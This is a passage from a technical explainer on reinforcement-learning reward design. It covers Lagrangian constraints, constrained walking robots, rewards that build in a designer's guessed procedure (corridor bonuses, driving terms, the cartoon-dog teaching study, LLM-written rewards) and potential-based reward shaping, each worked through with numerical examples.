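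where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current penalty per unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ to λ + β(J_C(π) − d), but never lets it fall below 0. Here β is a step size. The penalty therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit.

In the three-step example, take β = 1 and suppose that in every round the agent finds the best policy for the current penalty. The penalty starts at 0, so the agent always takes the shortcut. Its cost is 0.9 over the limit, so the penalty rises to 0.9, then 1.8, then 2.7. Once the penalty is above 1.9, the agent switches to the permitted route. Its cost is then 0.1 below the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.1 a round until it is back at 1.8, when the agent takes the shortcut again and the cycle repeats. In each cycle the agent takes the shortcut in one round out of ten, exactly as the limit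 allows. But none of these policies is the best one within the limit, because each takes the shortcut either always or never.

### A policy that no fixed penalty can single out

Szepesvári gives a two-state example of the same difficulty in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. In the left state, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or move right. In the right state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1. The main reward and the constraint reward are identical except for the move from left to right, which has a main reward of 1 and a constraint reward of -1. The agent should maximize the main reward while keeping the expected constraint reward at 0 or above.

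Let γ = 0, so that only the first step counts, and let the agent start on the left with probability 0.8. If it stays left with probability p whenever it is there, its expected rewards are

- main: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p
- constraint: −0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 0.8p − 0.6

The constraint requires p ≥ 0.75, and the main reward falls as p rises, so the best choice is p = 0.75, which gives a main reward of 0.4. An agent that always moves right earns 1 but violates the constraint. An agent that always stays earns 0.2, the most a deterministic policy can earn while satisfying the constraint.

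The 0.75 is due to the right-hand starts, which produce a surplus of 0.2 on the constraint reward. This surplus lets the agent move right in a quarter of its left-hand starts and still meet the constraint. If it started on the left only half the time, the surplus would be large enough for it to move right every time. The best policy therefore depends on how often the agent starts in each state, whereas in an ordinary MDP some policy is best from every starting state.

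If the designer replaces the constraint with a fixed weight λ on the constraint reward, moving right from the left state is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every value of p earns 0.4, so p = 0.75 is optimal, but so are the policies that break the constraint. Szepesvári stresses that even the ideal multiplier doesn't turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. The solution must also keep the multiplier from changing. At p = 0.75 the constraint reward is 0, so λ stays at 1, while at p = 0.5 it is −0.2 and λ would rise.

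Skalse and Abate prove a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They rank policies that miss the threshold by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it by the main reward. A single reward can reproduce this ranking of all policies in only three cases: when the two rewards rank policies identically, when no policy can get above the threshold, or when every policy meets it. This is because, if a single reward can express some combination of several rewards, a weighted sum of them can too.

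The two-state example shows why a weighted sum isn't enough. Policies get better as p rises to 0.75, because they come closer to meeting the constraint, and then get worse because they give up main reward. But the return from any single reward in this example has the form a + bp, which can't rise and then fall.

An absolute ban is one of the exceptions, since no policy can ram a door fewer than zero times. In the shortcut example, a penalty above 10 makes obeying the ban optimal. But the penalty doesn't give the ban absolute priority over speed in the ranking of the other policies.

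Szepesvári notes that a company may find it hard to explain why it randomly chooses what each customer sees or how a car drives. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder to solve. With finitely many states and actions, linear programming can find the best random policy, but even determining whether there is a deterministic policy that meets the constraints is NP-hard.

### Game characters and the cost of tuning weights

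Constraints also appeal to designers because people can understand them. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) wanted an easier way to specify how video-game characters should behave. Their test character had to reach a green tile in a small arena, and it could move, turn, jump and recharge its energy. Each unwanted behaviour had a cost function equal to 1 on steps where it occurred and 0 otherwise, so its limit was the maximum share of steps on which it was allowed.

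| Behaviour | Largest permitted share of steps |
|---|---|
| Not looking at a marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
| Standing in lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy level | 1% |

They first tried to get the right behaviour with fixed penalties. They gave each penalty seven possible weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and tested every combination.

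- With a penalty only for not looking at the marker, all seven agents met the limit and several also did well at reaching the tile.
- With a second penalty for standing in lava, 2 of 49 agents met both limits and did well at the task.
- With a third penalty for running out of energy, none of 343 did.

Lagrange multipliers worked when Roy and colleagues imposed each of the five limits on its own. When they imposed all five at once, the character obeyed them but never learned to reach the tile. They fixed this by adding a constraint that the character reach the tile in 99% of attempts. While it falls short of that, the multiplier for this constraint also increases the weight on the main reward, so the character can break some rules while it learns the task. With this change, it met all five limits and reached the tile. The method also worked with four of the limits in a much larger world with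 buildings and uneven ground, where the limit on lava was 0.1% of steps and the required success rate was 80%.

They also had to keep the multipliers from growing without limit. In one test, they set an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for the first 7.5 million steps. The ordinary multiplier kept rising until learning collapsed, and the agent didn't recover when they replaced the rule with a feasible one. Rescaling the multipliers so that all the weights add up to 1 prevented this.

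The comparison is somewhat biased against fixed weights. Seven values per penalty is a coarse grid, and suitable combinations may lie between those tested. The fixed-weight agents also trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five constraints trained for 10 million. Still, each new penalty multiplies the number of weight combinations by seven, and a designer who wants the agent in lava less often can lower a limit from 1% to 0.1% without guessing a new weight.

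Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 did. They concede that a finer search might well find a suitable weight. They argue that a poor weight changes the problem being solved, whereas a poor step size only makes the solution to the original problem worse.

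They also argue that limits make people more accountable for changes. Relaxing a limit from 1% to 5% visibly changes the requirement, while cutting a penalty weight from 2 to 0.5 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. However, Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences, where nobody can name a sensible threshold. They also warn that a model that meets a limit in training may exceed it in use, whether it was trained with constraints or penalties.

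### Constraints in walking robots

Energy use seems natural to limit, because a battery holds a known number of joules. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall, to walk with limits on motor energy and on left-right asymmetry in its gait. At 0.1 metres per second, the energy limit was 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. For comparison, they trained policies with nine penalty weights on energy. Low weights barely reduced energy use, and high ones made the robot fall.

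On the real robot, walking at about 0.12 metres per second, the constrained policy used 1.75 watts on average. A policy with an energy penalty used 3.91 watts, and a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the robot used 9.12 watts. These averages varied a lot between runs, and the gap was smaller in simulation, where the penalty policy used about 1.4 times as much power as the constrained one. The constrained robot walked with straighter knees and lighter steps, although nobody had programmed an efficient gait.

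The constraint still needed tuning. Huang and colleagues tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60 because it gave the best trade-off between energy use and stable walking, not because of the battery's size. They still had to search five values instead of nine, but a limit in joules at least let them estimate roughly how much power the robot would draw. They also kept twelve other reward terms with hand-set weights, including one for smooth actions. When they turned three of those terms into constraints as well, the robot's walks became much shorter. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer ways to stay upright than a four-legged robot, so several limits at once may leave too little room to learn.

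During training, a Lagrange multiplier usually starts at zero and rises only after violations, so the agent begins by breaking the rule. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a 60-kg robot learning on a real floor could wreck itself. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* therefore recalculates the reward weights at every step from how close the robot is to its limits. The weight on walking speed is 1 − (tilt / tilt limit)². It is 0.75 at half the permitted tilt and zero at the limit, where the robot learns only to tilt less.

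In simulation, the four-legged robot was supposed to tilt no more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) sideways or forwards, but an ordinary Lagrangian method let it tilt by about 20 degrees during training. With a carefully tuned fixed penalty, it broke the limit only three times in 25,000 steps, but reached only about 0.3 metres per second. With the new method, it broke the limit once in 50,000 steps and reached 0.6 metres per second. A physical robot then learned to walk from scratch in under an hour, in five separate trials, without falling. The method depends on small changes in behaviour having small effects. For a simulated one-legged hopper, which tips over easily, it reduced violations but couldn't guarantee that the robot would stay upright.

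The method in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) also lets an operator adjust the constraint settings after training, on the working robot. With a fixed penalty, the trade-off is already part of the trained policy, so changing it normally means retraining.

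## When an action reward encodes the designer's own guess at a procedure

Penalties, removed actions and limits enforce a rule equally well whether or not it is a good rule. That suits an owner who simply doesn't want doors rammed. But designers also use these tools, along with bonuses for particular actions, to make a robot follow a route or a way of walking that they only believe to be the best. The case against doing so goes like this:

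1. A reward on actions can make any policy that picks one action per state the only optimal policy.
2. Designers often reward the steps they would take themselves.
3. Those steps are sometimes not the best way to do the task.
4. So an agent that maximizes such a reward will sometimes settle on a worse method than it could have found, and a better learner will do so more reliably.

The proofs above establish the first claim, but they show only what a reward on actions can do. Whether a particular bonus changes the best policy depends on its size.

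### A bonus for the long way round

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for reaching the desk, with γ = 0.9. The designer always walks there along the main corridor, which takes five steps, and doesn't know that a second door in the kitchen allows a three-step route. Without a bonus, the kitchen route is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the corridor 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56.

To help the robot learn, the designer pays it a bonus b for every forward step in the corridor. The corridor is then worth

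6.56 + b(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = 6.56 + 4.10b

which is more than 8.1 once b exceeds about 0.38. With b = 0.5 the robot takes the corridor and scores 8.61. Its deliveries alone are worth 6.56, so the bonus has cost the owner 1.54, or 19% of what the robot could have achieved. A designer who watches only the training score won't notice, because 8.61 is higher than the 8.1 that the kitchen route would have earned.

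A larger bonus does more damage. One step from the desk, the robot can earn b + 10 by finishing, or it can step back for no reward, step forward again for b, and repeat forever. The second option is worth 0.9b + 0.9³b + … = 4.74b, which is more than b + 10 if b is above 2.68.

| Bonus per corridor step | Best policy | Value of the deliveries alone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | Kitchen | 8.1 |
| 0.38 to 2.68 | Corridor | 6.56 |
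| Above 2.68 | Pace up and down near the desk | 0 |

A small enough bonus is harmless here, but the safe size depends on how good the kitchen route is, and the designer doesn't know the route exists.

### Rewards for driving

The chess program that learns to take pieces and lose is hypothetical, but published reward functions contain many similar terms. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They were confident that 13 of the papers used rewards based on some idea of how to drive well, and judged that two more arguably did. Cars earned reward for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles or steering straight, and lost it for changing lanes or overlapping the oncoming lane.

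They call this practice unsafe when the designer has no assurance that the added terms leave the best policy unchanged. They checked eight of the 13 papers for such assurance and found none. None of the eight separated the added terms from the true objective either. Only two acknowledged using them, and only one described the harm, in a racing game where a car didn't take the best line because its reward kept it in the middle of the track. The practice is therefore unsafe in at least eight of the 19 papers. It may also be unsafe in the other five of the 13, but the review doesn't report that check for them.

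Several of these terms, such as the one for the car's position in its lane, depend only on the state, so state rewards carry this danger too. Action rewards let the designer prescribe more. A state reward can keep the car in the middle of the road, while a reward for steering straight prescribes the steering command itself.

The weights in a reward can also reflect the designer's idea of good driving. All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had chosen some reward terms, trained a car, watched it drive, and adjusted the reward until they liked the result. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm, training time and test roads that the designer used. Knox and colleagues accept such tuning when the designer keeps the hints separate from the true reward and tunes only the hints, or when watching the car changes the designer's mind about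 what the task is.

They also tested the rewards on an easy comparison between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both scores, seven gave the crashing car the higher score.

The other two preferred parking to a certain crash, but they still tolerated a great deal of risk. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −40 for crashing. It then rates driving above parking as long as more than four trips in five succeed. If each trip is 1 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 4.5 km. By this measure, none of the nine functions demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do. (One of the nine was for the racing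 game, where this hardly matters.)

These mistakes concern how bad a crash is rather than how to drive. But a designer who tunes the reward until the car drives has a motive to make them, because a heavy crash penalty can teach a car that drives badly never to set off. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty unchanged but starting training with a smaller one, then raising it to the true value as the car improves.

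### Rewarding steps one at a time

The pacing robot has a well-known real counterpart. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to FF's notes *Reward Shaping* (2021), the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it did better by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. A circle 10 metres across takes the bicycle 10 metres closer and then 10 metres further away, so at one point per metre of progress, each lap earns 10 points for no net progress.

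Most people seem to give rewards this way, not just careless ones. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to train cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to walk from the bottom left corner up two tiles and right two tiles to its house, without entering the four garden tiles. The teacher could respond to each step with anything from an electric shock (−1) to treats (1), including scolding (−0.5) and praise (0.5).

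A teacher who judges each step separately will create a loop that earns reward. Suppose the dog goes up, up and right along the path, then down through two garden tiles, and left to where it started. Four of these steps look correct, including the one out of the garden, and two look wrong. If the teacher gives +0.5 for each correct step and −0.5 for each wrong one, every lap earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so a dog that wanted only to maximize its reward would keep circling and never go home.

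In the first experiment, 39 people each responded to 24 steps, each taken by a different dog. Their feedback gave this lap a total reward of 1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 created at least one loop that a reward-maximizing dog could exploit. Thirty-five of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they weren't assuming that dogs ignore the total. Sixteen people rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, including steps away from the house, so a dog could gain reward just by pacing. Loops were about as common when the scale offered only physical responses (36 of 40 people) or only verbal ones (35 of 40).

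People do give less reward once a dog seems trained. Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog whose improvement was scripted. After two perfect days in a row, the lap was still worth 0.67. With another 41 people and seven perfect days, it was worth 0.19, which is not significantly different from zero.

In the next experiment the dogs really learned. Each of 180 people trained one of six learning algorithms for ten game days, without knowing which kind it was. Four of the algorithms maximized reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. People taught the task to these two but to none of the four reward-maximizers, which learned to stay on the path and collect rewards there without going into the house. All six algorithms could learn the task. A simulated teacher that rewarded only the final step into the house, and punished entering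 the garden or walking backwards, eventually taught it to all of them, though some learned faster than others. People did not lower their rewards for the dogs that were exploiting them. Two further groups of 180 people also had more trouble teaching the reward-maximizers. One group trained dogs that made no random moves, and the other saw pictures of children instead of dogs.

The participants were online workers reacting to one step at a time, whereas an engineer can simulate a reward function and fix it before using it. Still, the results suggest that sensible people write rewards an agent can exploit by repeating a loop of actions because they judge whether each step is right, while the agent maximizes the total reward.

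Designers could avoid the loops by using algorithms that treat feedback as evidence about the right action, but this would make the original problem worse because such algorithms are designed to reproduce the teacher's procedure exactly. An agent trained this way won't take a shortcut through the kitchen if the teacher thinks the corridor is correct.

### Rewards written by people and by language models

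Language models now write reward functions too, and they make some of the same mistakes. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) mostly used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to write extra rewards for agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In one task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the discounted rewards for a very long walk can add up to as much as 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, so walking can earn more than completing the task if completion is worth 1.

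Wang and colleagues also compared generated rewards with ones that people had written and tuned, and with no extra reward. The table shows the average success rate over ten runs, near the end of training, for four of their tasks. "Revised" means the language model could rewrite its reward function up to three times after seeing the results of short training runs.

| Task | No extra reward | Written by people | Language model, first attempt | Language model, revised |
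|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (DoorKey-8×8) | 2.3% | 100% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Corridor with a key (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Gap in a wall of lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Goal somewhere in four rooms (FourRooms) | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

Extra rewards greatly helped in the first task and hurt performance in the last, regardless of who wrote them. One likely reason is that every solution to the first task includes picking up the key and opening the door, so a designer who rewards those steps can't be wrong about the procedure. Searching four rooms has no such required steps. However, the results are success rates after a fixed 3,000 training episodes, so they don't show whether the extra rewards changed the best policy in the four rooms or only made it harder to learn.

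The figures probably overstate the benefit of revision. The model that revised its function also had advice about common failures, which the first-attempt version lacked. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three language models on two tasks, giving both versions the same advice and a full description of the task. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

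### What a prescribed gait costs

These examples show that people reward their own procedures, and that the rewards can backfire. They say less about how much better a procedure the agent could have found by itself. The best figures on this come from Fu and colleagues, who trained a 12-kg robot dog, the Unitree A1, without telling it how to move its legs. The reward on each step was

r = r_forward + 0.04 × r_energy + r_alive

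with three terms:

- r_forward = −20|forward speed − target speed| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)²
- r_energy = −(torque × joint speed, added up over the 12 motors)
- r_alive = 20 × target speed, as long as the robot stays up

A robot that stands still scores 0, because the first term subtracts 20 times the target speed and the third term, r_alive, adds the same amount back. A robot that walks straight at the target speed receives all of r_alive minus the energy penalty. In training, the robot first learned to stand still and then began to move.

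Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds. The robot learned to walk at the lowest speed, trot at the middle speed, and use a bouncing gait similar to a gallop at the highest. In simulation, they compared the energy the robot used under these policies with the energy it used under a conventional controller, which follows a prescribed gait and uses a model of the robot to plan the forces on its feet.

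| Target speed | Gait | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, prescribed gait | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 65% |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 47% |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 3% |

The two controllers differ in more than whether their gait is prescribed, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of prescribing one. The conventional controller also isn't designed to save energy, swings its legs along predefined paths, and computes its movements by a different method. A fair test would train the same algorithm twice with the same energy term, once with an added reward for a prescribed gait and once without. The advantage in the last column also almost disappears at the highest speed.

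The order in which the feet landed can't explain much of the saving, because the learned policies arrived at the gaits that horses and sheep use. A designer who prescribed walking at low speed, trotting at medium speed and bouncing at high speed would have been right, but prescribing one gait for every speed and terrain would have been a mistake. In simulation, trotting was the most efficient gait only at around 0.9 metres per second, and on rocks and loose planks the real robot's steps followed no regular pattern.

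These results don't count against action rewards in general, because the energy term is itself an action reward. Without it, the robot tapped its feet so fast that it could have burned out its motors. When the reward included the term, five penalties that other designers add by hand, including those on torque and foot slip, all fell during training, even though none of them was in the reward. The energy term penalizes a real expense to the owner without specifying a gait.

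The designers still had to give some guidance about procedure. When they trained a single policy for all speeds, it never learned to bounce and trotted even at high speed, where trotting wastes energy. They solved this by having the new policy imitate the three specialists at first and gradually removing the imitation, so that only the reward was left by the end of training.

### When the designer knows better

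A designer's procedure may rest on knowledge that the agent can't get safely. Suppose the designer does know about the kitchen door but avoids it because of the pans of boiling water. If one trip in 500 through the kitchen scalds somebody, and a scald is as bad as losing 1,000 points, the expected loss is 2 points per trip. The kitchen route saves only 1.54 points, so the corridor is better. But a robot that learns from experience has a 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of making 500 trips through the kitchen without an accident, after which it would conclude that the kitchen is safe. Otherwise it learns of the danger by scalding someone, even if the reward penalizes scalds. Training in a simulator helps only if the simulator includes the boiling water.

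The agent may also be too weak to find a better procedure than the designer's guess. The argument against guessed procedures assumes a capable learner, but without extra rewards the agent in the key-and-door task succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Even a slightly wrong procedure would have been a great improvement. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work by Singh and colleagues, which found that the best reward to give a limited agent may differ from the true measure of success. This reason for rewarding a procedure weakens as agents improve, and a bonus that helps a weak agent reach the desk can keep a capable one from entering the kitchen.

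Familiar behaviour can also be valuable. People who know that the robot always uses the corridor can keep out of its way, and a technician can quickly see when something has gone wrong. An owner might reasonably give up 19% of the robot's performance for that. But that owner wants the corridor for its own sake, so the bonus has become a requirement on how the task is done. Avoiding the kitchen because of the boiling water is different, because the reason disappears if somebody puts the pans behind a barrier.

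### Telling a requirement from a guess

The test from the padded-bumper example works for any reward term. The designer asks whether they would still want the behaviour if another method got the same result with less effort and no hidden harm.

| Reward term | A cheaper method | Still wanted? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for corridor steps | The kitchen, with the pans behind a barrier | No, unless people value the routine | Guess |
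| Bonus for trotting | Bouncing, at 1.5 m/s | No | Guess |
| Penalty for changing lanes | Moving over to pass a stopped lorry | No | Guess |
| Penalty for energy use | A gait that uses less energy | The gait may change, but the owner still pays for energy | Requirement |
| Penalty for ramming doors | Ramming with a padded bumper | Yes, if people dislike it | Requirement |
| Penalty for overlapping the oncoming lane | Cutting a corner on an empty road | Yes, where the law forbids it | Disputed |

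Knox and colleagues classify the last term as a guess, but they also list obeying the law as something a good reward might measure. The designer could penalize crossing the line where that is illegal without penalizing driving close to it.

People may answer the question wrongly because they haven't noticed their own assumptions. An owner who says "I'd rather it used the corridor" may say so only because they think the corridor is quicker. It is better to show the owner two trips that arrive at the same time, one by each route, and ask which they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of runs, and warns that the score can mislead if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes.

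Asking designers for their reasons also helps. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers keep a public record of why they chose each part of a reward. If they added the corridor bonus "because it gets there sooner", the bonus is a guess, and the reward for arriving already covers what matters. It is a requirement if they added it "because the cooks don't want a robot in the kitchen". *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by first asking people for their objectives, then building the reward from those instead of from intermediate behaviours.

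A designer can also train the agent with and without the term and compare how it does on everything else. In the corridor example, deliveries are worth 6.56 with the bonus and 8.1 without it, so the bonus does harm unless somebody wants it for its own sake. A drop in performance when the term is removed proves less, because the agent may need the term only as a hint while learning. This is why performance in the key-and-door task collapses without extra rewards. A designer who finds such a hint can replace it instead of keeping or deleting it, since some kinds of hint provably leave the best policy unchanged.

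If nobody has settled the question before the robot is in use, the robot can allow for both answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and assume only that it led to good behaviour in the places the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. The reward is therefore not reliable evidence about lava, and a cautious robot goes around the lava. Similarly, if the designer of the delivery robot had tested it only in buildings with a single route, a bonus for corridor steps would be no evidence of an objection to kitchens.

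Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance of such an objection, and going through the kitchen against the owner's wishes reduces the reward by 4. The kitchen is then worth 8.1 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.9 on average, and the corridor 6.56. A robot that maximizes the average takes the kitchen, while one that guards against the worst case takes the corridor, because the kitchen might be worth only 4.1. If the robot can ask the owner first, it gets 0.7 × 8.1 + 0.3 × 6.56 = 7.64 on average, so asking is best as long as it reduces the reward by less than 0.74.

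## Giving hints about actions without changing which behaviour is best

The bonus for corridor steps did harm because the robot kept it. A designer can instead give the robot a bonus when it reaches a promising place and take it back when the robot leaves. This temporary bonus can still steer a robot that is still learning towards the corridor, but it can't make the corridor more valuable than the kitchen.

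### Hints about places

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how large the repayments have to be. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem promising. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

On a three-step path from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

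[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the task ends at s₃ and the designer sets Φ(s₃) = 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same happens on a path of any length. If the task never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

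Suppose the designer who favours the corridor sets the potential to 1 at the start, to 2, 3, 4 and 5 along the corridor, and to 0 everywhere else, including the kitchen. With γ = 0.9, the two routes compare as follows.

| Route | Extra reward on each step | Discounted total | Value of the delivery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | −1, 0, 0 | −1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Corridor | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, −5 | −1 | 6.56 | 5.56 |

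The kitchen is still better by 1.54. A robot that has not learned anything yet will favour the corridor, because its first step there gives a reward of 0.8, while its first step towards the kitchen gives −1. Pacing near the desk is no longer worthwhile either. Each step back gives −1.4 and each step forward again gives 0.5, so pacing forever comes to −5, while finishing gives 10 − 5 = 5.

The potential has to be zero where a trip ends, or the hints can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the robot can also end its trip by giving up in the lobby, one step from the start, and the designer has set the lobby's potential to 12. Giving up then earns 0.9 × 12 − 1 = 9.8, more than either route, because the trip ends before the 12 is subtracted for leaving the lobby. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out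 that the same applies when the software cuts off a training run after a fixed number of steps.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of change, except rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, a designer who knows how good the kitchen route is can keep the corridor bonus small enough to be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that are safe in a given task.

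Giving a bonus only once isn't enough to make it safe. Wang and colleagues note, in discussing rewards written by language models, that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which path is preferable. A single bonus of 2 for entering the corridor would raise that route to 8.56, above the kitchen's 8.1.

### Hints about actions

A potential on states can't be used to steer the robot towards turning the handle rather than ramming the door, because the shaping reward F depends only on the states before and after the action, and these are the same in both cases.

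In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method by giving a potential to each action in each state. The extra reward becomes

F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The sum cancels as before, but what remains is −Φ(s,a), which depends on the first action. For any policy, the action values under the new reward are therefore

Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

Suppose that at some junction, turning left is worth 5 and turning right is worth 4. The designer correctly guesses that left is better and sets the hint Φ to 3 for left and 0 for right. The robot then learns values of 5 − 3 = 2 for left and 4 − 0 = 4 for right. If it picks the action with the highest learned value, it will turn right, so a correct hint has led to the wrong choice. To avoid this, it has to pick the action with the highest learned value plus Φ, which is 2 + 3 = 5 for left and 4 + 0 = 4 for right.

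Before the robot has learned anything, its values are all 0, so under this rule it chooses by the hint Φ alone and turns left. As it learns, its values change to cancel any errors in Φ.

Wiewiora made this precise for potentials on states in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Suppose one learner receives the extra rewards and starts with all its values at 0, while another receives no extra rewards but starts with each value equal to the state's potential. If both take the first corridor step and move their estimates halfway to the new evidence, the first goes from 0 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the second goes from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 2 − 1) = 1.4. They still differ by 1, the potential of the start. This gap never changes, so the two behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state. A designer whose agent stores its values in a table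 can therefore set the initial values to the potentials instead of adding the extra rewards.

Large neural networks are harder to initialize this way, and some agents don't choose actions by comparing their values. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts action advice to policy-gradient methods.

### Turning ordinary advice into a potential

Designers usually think in rewards rather than potentials. "Go forward in the corridor" suggests a reward of 1 for each forward step. If the designer instead sets the *potential* of going forward to 1 on every tile, then without discounting, each forward step followed by another earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no reward for following the advice on those steps.

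Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed in 2015 that the agent should find the right potential itself. Write A(s,a) for the advice reward. The aim is that

γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = A(s,a), or equivalently Φ(s,a) = −A(s,a) + γΦ(s',a').

The second form is the usual equation for action values, with −A as the reward. An agent can therefore learn Φ alongside Q, by the same method, and use its latest estimate of Φ as the potential. If the advice is 1 on every step forever and γ = 0.9, Φ settles at −10, and the extra reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, which equals the advice.

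They argued that only the starting value of Φ could bias the agent's choices, so an agent that started with Φ = 0 needed no correction. In a 20 × 20 grid, they advised the agent to move right or down, towards the goal. When they added the advice directly to the reward, the agent found a loop that earned the extra reward and got worse at reaching the goal. When they used the learned potential instead, the agent learned faster than one without advice.

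They also tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps. The advice was a small reward for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole leaned. Near the end of training, the agent with the learned potential lasted 9,982 steps on average, compared with 9,511 when they added the advice directly and 5,115 without advice. Those figures use the best discount factor for each method. With the same factor for all three, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115.

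This method may still change which behaviour is best, however, because the extra reward equals the advice on average once Φ has settled. An ordinary bonus of 0.5 per corridor step makes the corridor the best route, so an extra reward that averages 0.5 per corridor step must do the same, unless the agent corrects for it when choosing actions.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake in the proof. The proof adds up the extra rewards from time 0, which leaves −Φ₀. But an agent choosing at time t will receive only the later rewards, which add up to −Φₜ, where Φₜ is the potential at that moment. Starting Φ at 0 removes this term only for the first choice.

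Behboudian and colleagues' counterexample is a grid of four squares. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, γ is 0.3, and a bad adviser gives 1 for every move away from the goal. If the advice counts as ordinary reward, an agent next to the goal can step away for 1, step back for 0, and repeat this forever. This yields 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10, which is more than the 1 for reaching the goal. The agent with the learned potential did not converge to the optimal policy, even when they made it explore more.

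Adding the current Φ to the learned values corrected the method, and the agent overcame the bad advice. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice, because good advice keeps lowering Φ as the agent learns. Suppose Φ was −1 when the agent formed its estimate for a good action and has since fallen to −3. The estimate is Q + 1, and adding the current Φ gives Q − 2, so the recommended action looks 2 points worse than it is.

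### Fading the advice out

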